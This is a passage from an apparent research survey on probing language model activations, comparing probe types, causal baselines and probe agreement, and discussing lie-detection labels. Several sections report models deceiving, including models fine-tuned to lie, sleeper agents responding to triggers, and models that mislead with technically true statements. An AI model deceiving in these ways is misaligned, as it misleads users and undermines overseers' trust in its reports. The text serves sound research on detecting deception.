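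The max-margin probe classifies statements better, because x − 0.5y equals t exactly. Given a true statement with an unusual f of −3, it still outputs "true", while the difference-of-means probe outputs "false" because x is −0.5. The difference-of-means probe is better for editing. To turn a false statement with f = 1 into a true one, the difference-of-means edit adds (2, 0) and leaves f at 1. The max-margin edit, scaled by the same rule that Marks and Tegmark used, adds (1.6, −0.8), which also makes t equal to 1 but reduces f to 0.2.

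The probe whose direction most affects a model's output need not be the most accurate for reporting encoded values. When Mallen and colleagues reflected quirky models' activations across each probe's boundary, the difference-of-means direction affected the output far more than the logistic regression or LDA directions did. But logistic regression recovered more of the correct answers when the test questions were as hard as the training questions. A strong effect is evidence that the model uses something correlated with the direction, so a researcher who wants to steer a model has good reason to prefer the difference of means.

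### A baseline with different rules

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) consider a different causal effect, namely how the language model's training affects the probe's accuracy. They train a language model on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The text gives the robot's first and last positions, but never the ones in between. If a probe can predict these intermediate positions, either the language model learned to track them or the probe computed them from the program.

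To separate the two, Jin and Rinard compare the real rules with an alternative set in which the same commands have different effects. Let A(R, S) be the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from text that follows the rules R, and the probe's labels follow the rules S. With real rules M and alternative rules M′, the quantity of interest is

A(M, M) − A(M′, M)

This is how much accuracy the probe loses if the language model never learned the real rules. Measuring it directly would mean training a second language model. Jin and Rinard prove that a cheaper comparison is enough if the alternative is at least as easy in two respects:

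A(M′, M′) ≥ A(M, M)
A(M, M′) ≥ A(M′, M)

Suppose a probe on one language model reaches 90% accuracy on states that follow the real rules and 70% on states that follow the alternative rules. The second condition implies that a probe on a language model trained on the alternative rules would reach at most 70% on the real states. At least 20 of the 90 percentage points therefore depend on what the language model learned. The first condition gives the same guarantee with the two sets of rules exchanged.

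Random labels can fail these conditions because they may be harder to predict than the real ones under any language model. A gap between real and random labels might then reflect only this difference in difficulty. A good alternative requires similar work from the probe, so that the language model's training is the main difference. However, the conditions involve a language model that nobody trains, so the researcher has to argue from the design of the rules that the conditions hold.

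Jin and Rinard conclude that their language model learned to represent the intermediate states. They acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to natural language, because it is unclear what English text would look like if "dog" were a different part of speech. The result is also an average over many inputs, so it can show that a language model contributed to a probe's success, but not that the probe's output for any particular input matches the value the model encodes.

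### When probes agree

If three probes each get 10% of encoded values wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on only 0.1% of inputs. Independence is rarely plausible, because the probes are usually trained on the same vectors and labels, as the linear and MLP probes on BERT were.

Probes with different aims can still make the same error. If two probes are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS, which enforces consistency, with principal components, which ignore it. The two always agreed more often than this formula predicts. Some excess is expected because some questions are harder for any probe. But both methods also learned the random words "Banana" and "Shed", and their agreement in that experiment showed only that the words were prominent.

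Agreement between probes is more informative when they could have gone wrong in different ways. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates methods based on the geometry of the vectors (support vector machines and difference of means) from methods that maximise the probability of the labels (logistic regression and MLPs). But probes from different groups can still fail in the same way. For example, a support vector machine and logistic regression can converge to the same max-margin boundary and so give weight to the same irrelevant feature.

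Datasets can share errors too. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, the 18 datasets came from three earlier papers, and probes transferred best between datasets from the same paper. Each paper had its own style of prompt, so success on five datasets from one paper may show little more than success on one. It is harder for a probe trained on statements about cities to succeed on film reviews in another format.

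Agreement between probes on neighbouring layers is weak confirmation, because each transformer layer adds to the vector it receives and most of the content carries over. Disagreement between layers can be more useful. Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of probes on all layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on other questions departed from this pattern. With supervised probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers could treat an unusual pattern as a sign that the model's output might not be trustworthy without deciding which layer was right.

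### When the labels are in doubt

A researcher can at least label a sentence's grammatical number reliably, but can't do the same for lies. A false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false, so the researcher would have to know what the probe is supposed to find before assigning the label.

Researchers usually infer the label from behaviour in another context. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset called Liars' Bench, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This excludes errors caused by ignorance. But answering correctly elsewhere does not prove that the model represented the correct answer while following the instructions, and a probe might learn to detect the instructions instead of the lie. The study therefore also tests its probes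 on three types of lie they were not trained on. Only one of the study's four models had data for all three, which limits the comparison.

Role-play makes the label harder to define. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three language models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the character from the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts.

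What a good probe should output here is also debatable. If the aim is to find false statements, it should flag the conspiracy theorist's claims. If the aim is to find dishonesty, the answer depends on whether a model that plays a character is lying. There is a similar doubt about the sleeper agents that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied, because their response to the trigger may be closer to a reflex than to a strategy for deceiving anyone. We can't tell which it is from a detector's accuracy.

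A truth probe can miss deception even if it classifies every statement's truth correctly. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some language models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, a car seller might truthfully say that a car "passed its last inspection" without adding that the inspection was ten years ago. A probe that classifies this statement as true is correct, but a researcher who scores it against deception labels will count an error.

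*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions behind existing truth probes and proposes a probe with more than two classes. A two-class probe must label every statement true or false, even those the model may have learned nothing about.

Asking the model whether its own statements are truthful is a useful baseline because it requires no probe. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that models it had fine-tuned to lie classified their own statements as truthful or not with an average AUROC of 0.82. Its best technique, which used a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. Anthropic had not trained these models to defend their lies when questioned, so the baseline may be much weaker for a model that defends its lies.

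Cooney tried to make the labels reliable by verifying what each trained model believed. The 13 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Cooney kept those whose hidden beliefs appeared in this reasoning and carried over to new tasks. The best detector read the same reasoning and had an accuracy of 0.82 when truthful and untruthful cases count equally. Cooney attributes part of its lead to the verification, which favours beliefs that a reader can find in the text. A model whose belief did not appear in its written reasoning would have failed the verification, but a probe would be most useful for such a model.
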